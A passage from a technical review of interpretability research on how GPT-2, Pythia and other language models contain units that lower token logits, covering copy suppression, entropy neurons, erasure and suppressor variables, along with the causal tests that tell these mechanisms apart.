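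Often the attended token was among the ten tokens that the head lowered most, but not first. In 90% of those cases, the token lowered most was closely related to the attended one, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons", or "wrapping" for "Wrap". The similarity of the tokens' vectors explains only part of this. McDougall and colleagues suspect that the head suppresses a word together with its variants. This would make sense, because a model that wrongly repeats a word may well repeat it in another form.

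### The attention weights

A head that lowers whatever it attends to could still be unrelated to copying. For example, it might attend to the previous word or to rare words. The second step of the hypothesis requires the head to attend to a token because the model is about to predict that token.

Attention depends on a match between a query, which the head computes from the current position, and a key, which it computes from each earlier position. To simulate a model predicting "love", McDougall and colleagues used the unembedding vector of "love" as the input to the query, then computed the query's match with the key of every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the best-matching key was the token's own.

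However, this result has a simpler explanation. A head that just attends to earlier copies of the current word might pass the same test, because GPT-2 Small uses one matrix for both input and output, so the vector for "the model predicts love" is related to the vector for "this word is love". In "All's fair in love and", such a head would attend to any earlier "and", and its attention would not depend on the prediction of "love".

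So they repeated the calculation using a representation of the current word as the query. If L10H7 attended to copies of the current word, the match should have been at least as good as it was with the predicted word. Instead it was clearly worse. The typical token ranked first when it was the predicted word, but only between about 65th and 80th when it was the current word. The pattern reversed when they tested a head known to attend to repeated words. For that head, the typical token ranked second as the current word and below 1,900th as the predicted word. This control shows that the calculation can distinguish the two kinds of head.

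### Keeping only copy suppression

Each of these tests checks one step of the hypothesis. To find out how much of the head's behaviour the whole hypothesis covers, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does that the hypothesis doesn't describe and measured the damage. The usual ablation instead removes the activity of interest and keeps the rest.

Most of the head's usefulness comes from its direct effect on the output, so the analysis could concentrate on that effect. Removing the direct effect raised the model's average loss by 0.0102, from about 3.03, while removing all the head's effects through later parts of the model raised the loss by 0.0016.

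The head's output at any position is a sum of vectors, one from each position that it attends to. The ablation changes these vectors in two ways. The first concerns attention. At each position, it keeps the vectors from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model is most strongly predicting at that point, according to the logit lens, and replaces the others with averages. The second concerns the output. If $r_S$ is the vector from earlier token $S$, and $\hat w_S$ is that token's unembedding vector scaled to length 1, the ablation keeps only

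$$\min(0,\; r_S\cdot\hat w_S)\,\hat w_S$$

This is the part of $r_S$ that directly lowers the token $r_S$ came from. If $r_S$ raises that token, this part is zero. For "All's fair in love and", the ablated head can lower "love" and do almost nothing else.

To score the result, they compared two KL divergences from the normal model, averaged over OpenWebText. $D_{\text{CSPA}}$ is the divergence after this ablation, which they call copy suppression-preserving ablation, and $D_{\text{MA}}$ is the divergence when an average replaces the head's whole direct effect:

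$$\text{Effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{CSPA}}}{D_{\text{MA}}}$$

If removing the head gave a divergence of 0.10 and keeping only copy suppression gave 0.02, the hypothesis would explain 80% of the effect. The actual figure for L10H7 was 76.9%. Restricting only the output gave 81.1%, and restricting only the attention gave 95.2%, so most of what the hypothesis misses is in the head's output. The hypothesis explained more of the effect, 88.1%, in the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the prediction most.

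The 76.9% is hard to interpret alone, because even a wrong hypothesis could score above zero. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same ablation to other heads in the last three layers, none scored as high as L10H7, but many scored over 50%. Some of L10H7's score therefore probably reflects what late heads have in common, such as acting on words that are already likely.

The result also depends on the measure used. With average loss instead of KL divergence, the hypothesis explains 82% of the head's effect, but errors that raise the loss on some words can cancel errors that lower it on others. When the researchers counted the size of each change regardless of direction, the figure fell to 45%. They attribute much of the shortfall to the many positions where the head has little useful effect.

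### What the attention test leaves out

The restriction on attention is also more lenient than it sounds. It discards the vectors from most tokens but leaves the head's attention to the remaining ones as it was in the normal run. A head that attended to "love" for an unrelated reason would pass, as long as "love" was among the likely next words.

McDougall and colleagues therefore tried a stricter version. They recomputed the head's attention to each earlier token using only the part of the query that lies along that token's unembedding vector, which represents a prediction of that token. This recovered 25% of the head's effect. They then included predictions of related words and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. These changes raised the figure to 61% on text they had not used for fitting.

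So L10H7 must also read something outside the unembedding directions, which nobody has identified. This extra input seems to serve the same suppression. In 39 of the 57 worst remaining failures, the head attended most to a capitalised word, far more often than expected by chance. The researchers think the stricter version mostly failed to detect predictions of names, which the head suppressed as usual.

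However, the unembedding direction does have a causal effect. In the naming task, the researchers took the output of one name mover, kept only the part that raises the right name, and added increasing amounts of it to the input from which L10H7 and L11H10 compute their queries. The more they added, the more both heads attended to that name. This is the direct test of support that the previous section recommended.

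McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain precisely when the head acts or how strongly. They can say that L10H7 will oppose "love" in the example, but they have no rule that predicts whether it will subtract half a logit or two logits, and even a perfect account of the attention weights wouldn't provide one.

### When the head helps

Copy suppression is useful only when the copied word is wrong. McDougall and colleagues looked at the 5% of positions in OpenWebText where L10H7 reduced the loss most, which account for half of its total benefit. In 80% of a sample of these positions, a word from earlier in the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions, the head attended strongly to it, and it was among the ten tokens the head lowered most. These three conditions correspond to the steps of the hypothesis. In one of these cases, from a passage about passwords at the software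 company Adobe, the model was about to repeat "Adobe" where the next word was "passwords".

Over the whole dataset, L10H7 increases the loss at almost as many positions as it reduces it. Most heads in the last layers also have a harmful direct effect at more than a quarter of positions. L10H7 still reduces the loss overall because its benefits are larger on average than its harms. It also makes the model's predictions less confident, whereas most heads make them more confident. Removing its direct effect changes GPT-2 Small from slightly underconfident to overconfident on average.

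That direction follows from the measurements by McDougall and colleagues, in which the head reduces overconfidence. Their text states the opposite direction, probably by mistake.

### Why removing a copier costs so little

Copy suppression also explains some of the self-repair that researchers see when they remove helpful heads. Suppose a copying head adds 3 to the logit of "Mary" and L10H7 subtracts 1.5, for a total of 1.5. Without the copying head, L10H7 has no prediction of "Mary" to suppress, so its −1.5 disappears as well. Removing a head that contributed 3 therefore lowers the logit by only 1.5, from 1.5 to 0, although no other part of the model has started promoting "Mary".

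| | Copier | L10H7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | +3 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Copier removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

McDougall and colleagues measured this in the naming task by removing the name movers and recording how every later part's contribution changed. If part $c$ contributes $x_c$ to the logit difference before the removal and $y_c$ after it, its share of the self-repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

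In the example, L10H7 changes by +1.5. If a backup head also went from 0 to 0.5, L10H7's share would be 1.5 out of 2, or 75%. In GPT-2 Small, L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39%.

To confirm the cause, the researchers replaced only what the negative heads received from the name movers with activity from sentences about unrelated people. Normally the negative heads attend much more to the right name than to the wrong one. After the change, the gap in attention fell to 0.08 for L10H7 and almost exactly zero for L11H10. The heads' extra attention to the right name therefore depends on the name movers having copied it.

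Much of the remaining self-repair comes from backup heads, which, unlike suppressors, raise the logits of the names they attend to. They attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it, so removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend to it more. The 39% applies to one task in one model, so it isn't a good estimate of how much self-repair comes from suppressors elsewhere.

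The two negative heads also compensate for each other. When L10H7 has lowered a word's logit, L11H10 has less to suppress, so removing L10H7 makes L11H10 suppress more.

### Does it suppress falsehoods?

Ortu and colleagues had also studied this head but described it differently. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model could copy "Indonesian" or recall "English", and it nearly always copied. L10H7 and L11H10 favoured the true answer, and they suggested that these heads help the model recall facts by suppressing the copying of false statements.

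If that were right, these heads would be valuable to anyone who wants a model to resist misinformation in its prompt. Strengthening them might make the model more truthful. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, compared this idea with general copy suppression. They started by repeating the original experiment, in which they multiplied the heads' attention to the false word by a chosen factor. Out of 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 gave the true answer this often:

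| Factor | True answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65 |
| 1 (normal) | 412 |
| 2 | 1,377 |
| 5 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 70 |

Strengthening random heads in the same layers by factors of up to 10 had little effect, so the rise comes from these particular heads. At a factor of 100, the model mostly produces neither answer.

Both explanations fit this table. To distinguish between them, Campregher and colleagues replaced the false word in each prompt with the true one, so that the model read "The official language of Australia is English" and only had to repeat "English". Strengthening the head should make the model less accurate on these prompts if the head suppresses copying, but should make no difference if it suppresses only falsehoods. GPT-2 did become less accurate, dropping below 90% at a factor of 5 and below 70% at a factor of 10. Strengthening three comparable heads in Pythia-6.9B also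 brought accuracy below 70% at a factor of 10, and Pythia's wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also".

This is strong evidence against complete selectivity. Multiplying an attention weight of zero leaves it at zero, so the heads must normally attend to true words at least a little. They may still attend more to false words than to true ones. A factor of 10 can also push an attention weight above 1, which never happens in a normal run. Comparing the heads' unmodified effects on the true and false versions of each prompt would show how selective they are.

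A further result suggests that the heads aren't recalling facts. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contains the answer, as in a question about which company makes a Toyota Corolla. At a factor of 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others, where it gave neither the true nor the false answer 45% of the time. Suppressing the false word lets the model output another word, which is the true answer only if something else in the model supports it. The gap was much smaller for Pythia-6.9B, probably because a larger model remembers more facts.

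Campregher and colleagues also found that the heads' effects depend on the subject matter. In GPT-2, the type of answer changed how strongly the main heads acted, but not whether each favoured the true or the false answer. In Pythia-6.9B, two heads favoured the true answer for some types and the false one for others. Their average effects were 0.00 and 0.03, so ranking heads by average effect would have missed both. It is hard to judge from two models of different families whether this specialisation grows with model size.

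### Larger models

The evidence from other models weakens as the models get larger. McDougall and colleagues ran the attention-weight test on every head in GPT-2 Medium. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that most suppressed the correct name in the naming task. This is a good replication because the test uses only the weights and doesn't require choosing heads in advance. The researchers also found copy-suppressing heads in Pythia models of up to about 6 billion parameters, though the effects were weaker.

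In Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, McDougall and colleagues found heads that lower the logits of copied words on ordinary text, but the direct effects were much smaller again. They suggest that a model with more heads spreads the suppression across more of them. In the naming task, the heads no longer divided into positive and negative groups, so these models probably solve it differently. The evidence for Llama-2 consists of direct effects on logits, so this report classes the heads as units with a negative contribution. Only L10H7 has been through the full set of tests that supports a stronger claim.

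### Why training produces such a head

McDougall and colleagues explain what the head does but leave open why it exists. They suggest it may form to reduce overconfidence, to correct earlier heads that copy too readily, or because GPT-2 uses one matrix for input and output, which by itself biases the model toward repeating the current word. The last idea can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia models use separate matrices and have such heads too.

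They proposed looking at models partway through training to see whether suppression and copying appear together. *Copying Before Suppression* has since reported a similar study of three Pythia models on the naming task. Early in training, all three pass through a period of favoring the repeated, wrong name. At its worst point, the smallest model chooses the right name only 31.7% of the time, because heads that copy the repeated name are already active.

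At the worst point in training, the head that later suppresses the repeated name is almost inactive. In the smallest model, it gives the name's second mention less than 1% of its attention at that point, 85% a thousand training steps later, and 93% at the end. Transplanting the head's final weights into the early model was enough to reverse the wrong preference, moving the average logit difference from −0.75 to +0.85. Across the three models, the transplant closed 35% to 68% of the gap between the worst point and the end of training.

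The order fits the idea that suppression forms to correct copying, although the paper notes that the training data could also produce this order. It is also unclear whether these heads work like L10H7, since they lower the wrong name in the sentence, while L10H7 lowers the right one. The attention-weight test would show whether they, too, attend to a word because the model is about to predict it.

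## Other reasons for a negative contribution

L10H7 does inhibit the words it appears to inhibit. Other units give the same measurements for different reasons, and several would also pass the basic ablation test, because removing them makes the target more likely. A unit can make a target less likely by promoting competing outputs, shrinking every logit, erasing stored information, cancelling noise or blocking signals that support the target. Each takes a different test to rule out.

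### The unit promotes rivals

A unit that raises B reduces A's logit minus B's just as one that lowers A does. Centring the logits helps to tell them apart, but the rest of the vocabulary matters as well. Each of these three units, in a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, reduces the difference by 1:

| What the unit writes | Centred effect on A | Centred effect on B | Other tokens lowered as much as A |
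|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to A | −0.999 | +0.001 | 0 |
| +1 to B | −0.001 | +0.999 | 998 |
| +1 to B and 499 others | −0.5 | +0.5 | 499 |

In the first row, A is about 32 standard deviations below the average token. In the third row, A is only one standard deviation below average, as is half the vocabulary. That unit is a partition neuron, and its effect is not specific to A, although the half logit A loses could look like a clear negative contribution. So before calling a token the unit's target, it is worth checking how much the unit's effect on it differs from its effect on other tokens.

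Some real neurons lower a token's logit only as part of a trend across the whole vocabulary. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe *token frequency neurons*, which raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. They took the logarithm of each token's frequency in the Pythia models' training text and subtracted the mean. For three tokens that make up 10%, 1% and 0.1% of a text, this gives the direction $v = (2.3, 0, -2.3)$. A neuron that writes $-0.5v$ subtracts 1.15 from the common token's logit and adds 1.15 to the rare one's. If the common token is "the", the neuron looks like a suppressor of "the", even after centring, but it would lower the logit of any equally common token by the same amount.

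To test for this, Stolfo and colleagues ablated a neuron and then put the logits back to their earlier value along $v$. If $l$ holds the logits before the ablation and $l'$ the logits after it, the adjusted logits are

$$\tilde l = l' + \frac{(l-l')\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

For the invented neuron, this undoes the whole effect of the ablation. With a real vocabulary, a neuron that opposed only "the" would keep nearly all of its effect, because one token makes up very little of $v$. In Pythia-410M, the adjustment removed much of the effect that five selected neurons had on the loss. Stolfo and colleagues also found such neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B.

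Neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia-410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, which brings the model's predictions closer to the true token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model tends to predict common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, and that the neuron counters this. A researcher who measured only the neuron's effect on "the" would correctly conclude that the neuron suppresses it, but would miss most of what the neuron does.

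### The unit changes the scale of the logits

In the earlier example, halving logits of 2, 1 and 0 lowered A's probability from 0.67 to 0.51, although the change was not specific to A. A unit can shrink the logits like this by making the residual stream vector larger, because the final normalisation step divides by the vector's size.

Suppose the part of the stream that the unembedding vectors read has a length of 3. A neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it, in a direction that has no effect on any logit. The stream now has a length of 5, so the model divides by 5 instead of 3 and every logit shrinks to 60% of its former size:

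| | Logits of A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 1.2, 0.6, 0 | 0.54, 0.30, 0.16 |
| Neuron removed | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Neuron removed, scale frozen | 1.2, 0.6, 0 | 0.54, 0.30, 0.16 |

Ablation makes the neuron look like a suppressor of A, even after centring, because A's centred logit also rises, from 0.6 to 1. Freezing the normalisation scale at its original value makes this effect disappear. Another clue is that removing the neuron lowers B and C. When the logits shrink slightly, tokens whose logits are above the probability-weighted average become less likely and all the others become more likely, so a neuron that shrinks the logits seems to suppress whichever token is ahead.

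Researchers call these units *entropy neurons* because they change how widely the model spreads its probability. The one described earlier, in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium, stood out because its weights were among the largest in the model but it hardly affected any logit directly. Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron in the previous layer that writes in almost the opposite direction (a cosine of −0.886). Increasing its activation shrinks the normalisation scale and makes predictions more confident. Increasing the first neuron's activation also made some predictions more confident. The researchers set the neurons' activations to chosen values in these experiments, so the results don't establish how the model uses these neurons on ordinary text.

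Stolfo and colleagues also studied the neurons at their natural activations. They mean-ablated six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small on 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the scale free to change and once with it frozen, and measured how much the loss changed. The two measurements were about the same for 100 random neurons but differed substantially for the entropy neurons. In some cases, freezing the scale left only a small fraction of the full effect.

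Stolfo and colleagues also explain how a neuron can write so much to the residual stream and affect the logits so little. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen directions in it to almost zero. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively in those directions. The team found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

On repeated text, an entropy neuron is easy to mistake for a copy suppressor. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each repeated twice in a row. The model became much more confident during the second copy because it could repeat the first. When they prevented neuron 2378 in the last layer from rising above its average activation during the first copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. So the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence in copied words, as L10H7 also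 does. But L10H7 lowers the scores of particular words, while this neuron flattens the whole prediction and would do so even if the confidence didn't come from copying. In one ordinary text, it activated when the model was wrongly confident that "otherapy" came next, which kept the loss from rising as much.

Another way to test the mechanism is to remove the normalisation step. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models until they worked with a constant scale. Ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium increased the loss, but ablating them in the version without normalisation had no effect. In a control model that had the same fine-tuning but kept its normalisation, ablating them still increased the loss, but by less than in the original, so the fine-tuning accounts for part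 of the decline.

The same paper suggests that holding the scale fixed is a rougher approximation than researchers usually assume. Baroni and colleagues compared each attention head's direct logit attribution in GPT-2 Small with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output and let the scale change. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the effect. Part of the gap probably comes from subtracting each head's whole output, which is a zero ablation and tends to magnify what remains. Even so, a small negative attribution may have the wrong sign.

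Entropy neurons have since acquired a stronger label. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, conclude that they inhibit copying from the prompt. They used prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and recorded whether each model repeated the prompt's answer, gave the answer it had learned in training, or gave neither. Then they mean-ablated the entropy neurons in the last layer. With Phi-1.5, this meant 12 neurons:

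| Original answer | Switched to the prompt's answer | Same, for random sets of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Learned in training | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Neither | 2.5% | 0.3% |

These shifts are larger than chance would produce, but the neurons clearly don't determine whether Phi-1.5 copies, since 99.5% of the answers it had learned in training stayed the same. The ablation changed more answers than about 91% of random sets did in Mistral-7B and about 92.5% in Pythia-1.4B, which is weak evidence for a special role.

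A change of scale also shouldn't produce such switches, because the models always output their most likely token, and multiplying all the logits by the same number can't change which is highest. A constant that some models add after the division could make a small difference. The switches may therefore come from the small direct effects the neurons still have, in cases where two answers were nearly tied. Repeating the ablation with the scale frozen would test this. Until then, the evidence supports describing the neurons as regulating confidence, with a slight effect on copying.

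Entropy neurons may also not explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds mostly the same entropy neurons in both, with very similar weights. That comparison doesn't include how strongly the neurons activate, which could still differ.

### The unit clears away stored information

A transformer has many more units than its residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues therefore speculated that some units free up space by deleting what earlier units wrote, once later layers have used it. Such a unit writes the negative of the earlier vector. This can look like the unit is inhibiting a prediction, because even a vector unrelated to predicting the next token will overlap with some tokens' unembedding vectors.

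For example, suppose one unit stores the vector (2, 1), and the unembedding vector of "bottom" is (1, 0). Direct logit attribution then credits the unit with adding 2 to the logit of "bottom". A later unit clears the vector by writing (−2, −1), which appears to take 2 from "bottom":

| | Writer's effect on "bottom" | Eraser's effect on "bottom" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | +2 | −2 | 0 |
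| Eraser removed | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Writer removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the eraser raises "bottom" by 2, so the eraser suppresses "bottom" by the usual definition. But no part of the model had predicted "bottom", and the token rises only because the ablation leaves in place old data that the eraser would have removed.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case like this in GELU-4L, a four-layer model that Neel Nanda trained for interpretability research. For each unit, they measured how much of its output $b$ was still present in the residual stream $a$ at later points:

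$$\text{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if it is gone. For L0H2, a head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then fell close to 0 during the third layer's attention step. Six of the eight heads in that step wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they removed about 91% of its output in the median case.

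Janiak and colleagues then checked that the six heads were responding to L0H2. They subtracted L0H2's output from the input that determines what each head writes, but not from the input that determines where it attends. After the attention step, 91% of L0H2's output was still in the stream, compared with 12% in a normal run. The six heads therefore cancel most of L0H2's output because that output is in their input.

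The two sides also largely cancel in direct logit attribution. Janiak and colleagues measured how much L0H2 and the six erasing heads contributed to the gap between the model's top two predictions. The contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled 61% of what L0H2 seemed to add. Someone who examined only the later heads would see them repeatedly oppose tokens that an earlier head supports.

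Copy suppression also looks like this. In both cases, an earlier unit appears to promote a token, a later unit writes against that token, and the later unit stops doing so when the earlier one is removed. Ablating the later unit also raises the token's logit in both cases. To tell them apart, a test has to determine whether the earlier unit's output was a prediction.

One such test is to change the earlier unit's input text. Janiak and colleagues wrote four prompts whose likeliest next token happens to overlap with L0H2's output. For example, the model completes "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and L0H2 appeared to raise "bottom" relative to "top". They then replaced L0H2's input with each of 300 unrelated texts, and its apparent support for "bottom" stayed about the same. For comparison, they ran the test on the head with the highest attribution for each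 prompt, and those heads' contributions changed drastically. In the same test, a name mover in GPT-2 Small should stop supporting "Mary", because its input would no longer mention her.

The later unit's output can also help distinguish inhibition from erasure. An eraser has to cancel the whole stored vector, including parts that don't affect any token, but L10H7 keeps most of its effect when researchers reduce its output to the part that directly lowers the attended word's score. The unit's position helps too. Rushing and Nanda found neurons in the last layer of Pythia-160M that oppose a token in normal runs, and oppose it less after researchers remove an earlier head. No later layer could use any space these neurons freed, so they aren't managing memory for the rest of the network, though they might still be removing leftovers that would distort the prediction.

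It is less clear whether L0H2 stores anything. Janiak and colleagues didn't identify a unit that reads its output before the erasure. The part of its output that overlaps with the four tokens barely depends on the text, so it can't hold much information about the text. The evidence for erasure is strong, but it comes from one head in one small model, and the reason for the erasure is still a guess.

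### The unit subtracts noise

In statistics, a *suppressor variable* is an input that has no relation to what a model predicts but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another input. The term is unfortunate here, because such a variable suppresses the noise and not the output. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the problem with two sensors that record brain activity. The first picks up the signal of interest, $s$, mixed with noise, $n$, such as a heartbeat. The second picks up only the noise. Subtracting one from the other recovers the signal:

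$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n, \qquad y = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

The weight on $x_2$ is −1, as large as the weight on $x_1$, although $x_2$ contains no information about $s$. If $s$ is 1 or −1 and $n$ is 2 or −2, there are four equally likely cases:

| $s$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Output without $x_2$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| 1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | +2 |
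| −1 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −3 | −2 |

Removing $x_2$ doesn't change the average output for either value of $s$, but it raises the variance from 1 to 5. A researcher who tests $x_2$ only on prompts where it is strongly active would see just the first and third rows, where removing it always raises the output, so $x_2$ would look like a reliable suppressor.

It is therefore better to sort the prompts by something other than the unit's own activity, such as whether the target is a plausible next token in a language model. If the unit inhibits the target when it is plausible, mean ablation will raise the target's average logit on those prompts. If the unit only cancels noise unrelated to the target, mean ablation will leave that average unchanged but make the logit more variable. The average over all text can't distinguish these cases if the unit's effect on the output is linear, because mean ablation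 replaces the unit's activity with its average and so leaves the average logit unchanged.

Haufe and colleagues recommend converting the weights into a *pattern*, which is the covariance of each input with the output. In the example, the weights (1, −1) become the pattern (1, 0), which shows that only the first sensor carries the signal. In their second example, the uninformative sensor has a positive weight twice as large as the informative sensor's. The weighted output has a correlation of 0.92 with the right answer, compared with 0.83 for the informative sensor alone and 0.04 for the uninformative one. Neither the sign nor the size of a weight therefore indicates how an input relates to the answer.

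Other ways of scoring importance don't solve the problem. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyzed several methods on a general version of the two-sensor example. Gradients, setting an input's weight to zero, and shuffling its values between cases all assign importance to the noise sensor, while the pattern assigns it none. Shuffling assigns it exactly twice as much as zeroing because, in the example above, zeroing $x_2$ leaves the noise $n$ in the output, while shuffling also adds the noise from another case. Resample ablation has the same drawback. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found the same failing in simulations with several other popular methods, including SHAP.

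These methods correctly show that the model relies on $x_2$, but it is a mistake to conclude that $x_2$ is evidence against the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) makes a similar point, that a model may use an attribute only to remove related variance from other inputs.

But the pattern can't be the only test for a suspected inhibitor. A unit that always subtracts half of the target's support rises and falls with the target, so its covariance with the output is positive even though it pushes the output down. A covariance near zero suggests noise removal, but other values are inconclusive. Pure noise removal is unlikely for the suppression neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found, because the neurons' activity carries information about the tokens they suppress.

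These examples all concern the inputs to a classifier, but every unit in a network also adds up weighted inputs. Some negative weights inside networks serve a similar purpose, such as one that stops a car detector from responding to dogs when the same neurons represent both cars and dogs.

### The target lost its support

A target can also fall because the units that were promoting it have stopped. Attention heads, for example, often place most of their attention on a marker at the start of the text, which leaves little for other tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Medium, the median head's output when it attends to this marker is 19.4 times smaller than its output for an average token, so a head that attends only to the marker writes very little.

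Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that switch heads off in this way and tested the strongest candidate in layer 4, neuron 3594, on a head in the next layer. They deleted the neuron's contribution to that head's input and changed nothing else. Where the neuron had been active, the head now attended less to the marker and its output grew. They give five more examples of neurons that switch heads on or off.

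Suppose such a head would add 5 to the logit of "love" if it attended only to "love". It normally gives 0.8 of its attention to "love" and 0.2 to the marker, so it adds 4. If a neuron shifts the head's attention to 0.2 on "love" and 0.8 on the marker, the head adds only 1. The neuron has lowered the logit of "love" by 3, although its direct effect on that logit is zero. If the head had been copying "Beijing", the same neuron would have lowered the logit of "Beijing".

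An experimenter can test for this by activating the neuron while holding the target's promoters at the values they had when it was inactive. In the example, the head keeps adding 4 and the logit doesn't move, so the whole drop came from lost support. If the logit still fell by 1, direct inhibition would account for 1 of the 3 and lost support for the other 2. The experimenter has to include every promoter, because the effect of any that still fall will look like direct inhibition. Holding every part of the network between the neuron and the target at its earlier value removes the need for a complete list. The experimenter can also run the reverse test, leaving the neuron inactive and setting the promoters to their lower values. If the target falls by the full 3, the loss of support is enough to explain the drop.

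Sometimes the promoters come before the suspected unit, so it can't have caused them to fall. Comparing two kinds of text can easily mislead in this way. Neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small, the entropy neuron described earlier, is much less active on new text than on repeated text. This is largely because induction heads, which detect a repeated sequence and continue it, drive the neuron and have nothing to detect in new text. No inhibitor is needed to explain the difference. Stolfo and colleagues tested three induction heads by switching them off, which meant forcing them to attend only to the first token, while the model read repeated text. Switching off one of them, L5H1, reduced the neuron's activity significantly, and switching off the other two as well brought it close to its level on new text. Six other heads from the same layers served as a baseline.

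### The tests side by side

The table gives the results each explanation predicts when all five tests are applied to one unit. Unless otherwise noted, "rises" and "falls" refer to the target's centred logit. The third test applies only where an earlier unit seems to promote the target, and a dash means this test isn't relevant to that explanation. A unit can fit more than one row. For example, if a neuron both promotes rivals and lengthens the residual stream, freezing the scale would remove only part of its effect.

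| Explanation | Direct contributions across the vocabulary, centred | Remove the unit with the scale frozen | Give the earlier unit unrelated text | Mean-ablate the unit where the target is plausible | Activate the unit with later promoters held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It pushes the target down | Target far below most tokens | Rises | Earlier support disappears | Average rises | Falls |
| It promotes rivals | Rivals far above most tokens, target near zero | Hardly moves, rivals fall | – | Hardly moves, rivals fall | Hardly moves, rivals rise |
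| It changes the scale | All near zero | No change | – | Average rises if the target is ahead | Falls if the target is ahead |
| It clears stored information | Low for the target and for unrelated tokens | Rises | Earlier support remains | No change linked to the target | Falls |
| It subtracts noise | Low on some prompts, high on others | Rises or falls with the noise | – | Same average, more variation | Falls |
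| It cuts off the target's support | Target near zero | Rises | – | Average rises | No change |

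## When one internal unit inhibits another

A neuron that makes a copying head attend less to a word lowers the word's logit without directly reducing it through its own output. To describe such a neuron properly, a researcher has to identify both units and the link between them, then show that the link affects the output. The best-known example comes from the "John and Mary" sentences that also led researchers to L10H7.

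### Heads that redirect other heads

Wang and colleagues found four heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 Small that they called S-inhibition heads. The S stands for the sentence's subject, "John", whose name appears twice. At the end of the sentence, these heads attend to the second "John" and write a signal into the residual stream. The signal enters the queries of the name mover heads in later layers and reduces their attention to "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy her name to the output.

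For example, suppose a name mover's attention scores for "Mary" and "John" are both 2, so each name gets half of its attention, and the head raises each name's logit by 5 times the attention that name gets. Both logits then rise by 2.5. If an S-inhibition head lowers the score for "John" from 2 to 0, the attention becomes 0.88 for "Mary" and 0.12 for "John", and their logits rise by 4.4 and 0.6 instead. The S-inhibition head has therefore lowered the logit for "John" by 1.9 and raised the logit for "Mary" by 1.9 without writing directly to either.

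Wang and colleagues replaced only what the S-inhibition heads contributed to the name movers' queries with activity from sentences about three unrelated people. The name movers then attended more to "John" and less to "Mary". The original signal contained information about which name was repeated and where it first occurred, and the position information had the larger effect. The S-inhibition heads therefore act on the name movers' attention, mostly their attention to a position in the sentence, which direct logit attribution can't show.

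### What a claim about a chain needs

To claim that unit A affects an output by inhibiting unit B, a researcher needs to show that the connection from A to B is negative, that B becomes more active when A is removed, and that A's effect on the output passes through B. The third is the easiest to skip, because the first two can look like a complete explanation.

In the example below, A's activity is 4, and B's activity is 5 minus A's, with a floor of zero. In one version, B lowers the output's logit, and A affects the logit only through B. In the other, B has no effect on the output, and A raises the logit directly.

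| Intervention | B's activity | Output's logit if A works through B | Output's logit if A works directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Remove A | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| Remove A, hold B at 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Keep A, set B to 5 | 5 | −1 | 3 |

The first two rows are the same in both versions. A has a negative connection to B, removing A raises B, and removing A changes the output by 4. Only the joint interventions in the last two rows reveal whether B had anything to do with it. If $Y$ is the output's logit, $a$ and $b$ are the normal activities of A and B, $a_0$ is A's activity after removal, and $b_0$ is the activity B then takes, the share of A's effect that passes through B is

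$$\frac{Y(a,b)-Y(a,b_0)}{Y(a,b)-Y(a_0,b_0)}$$

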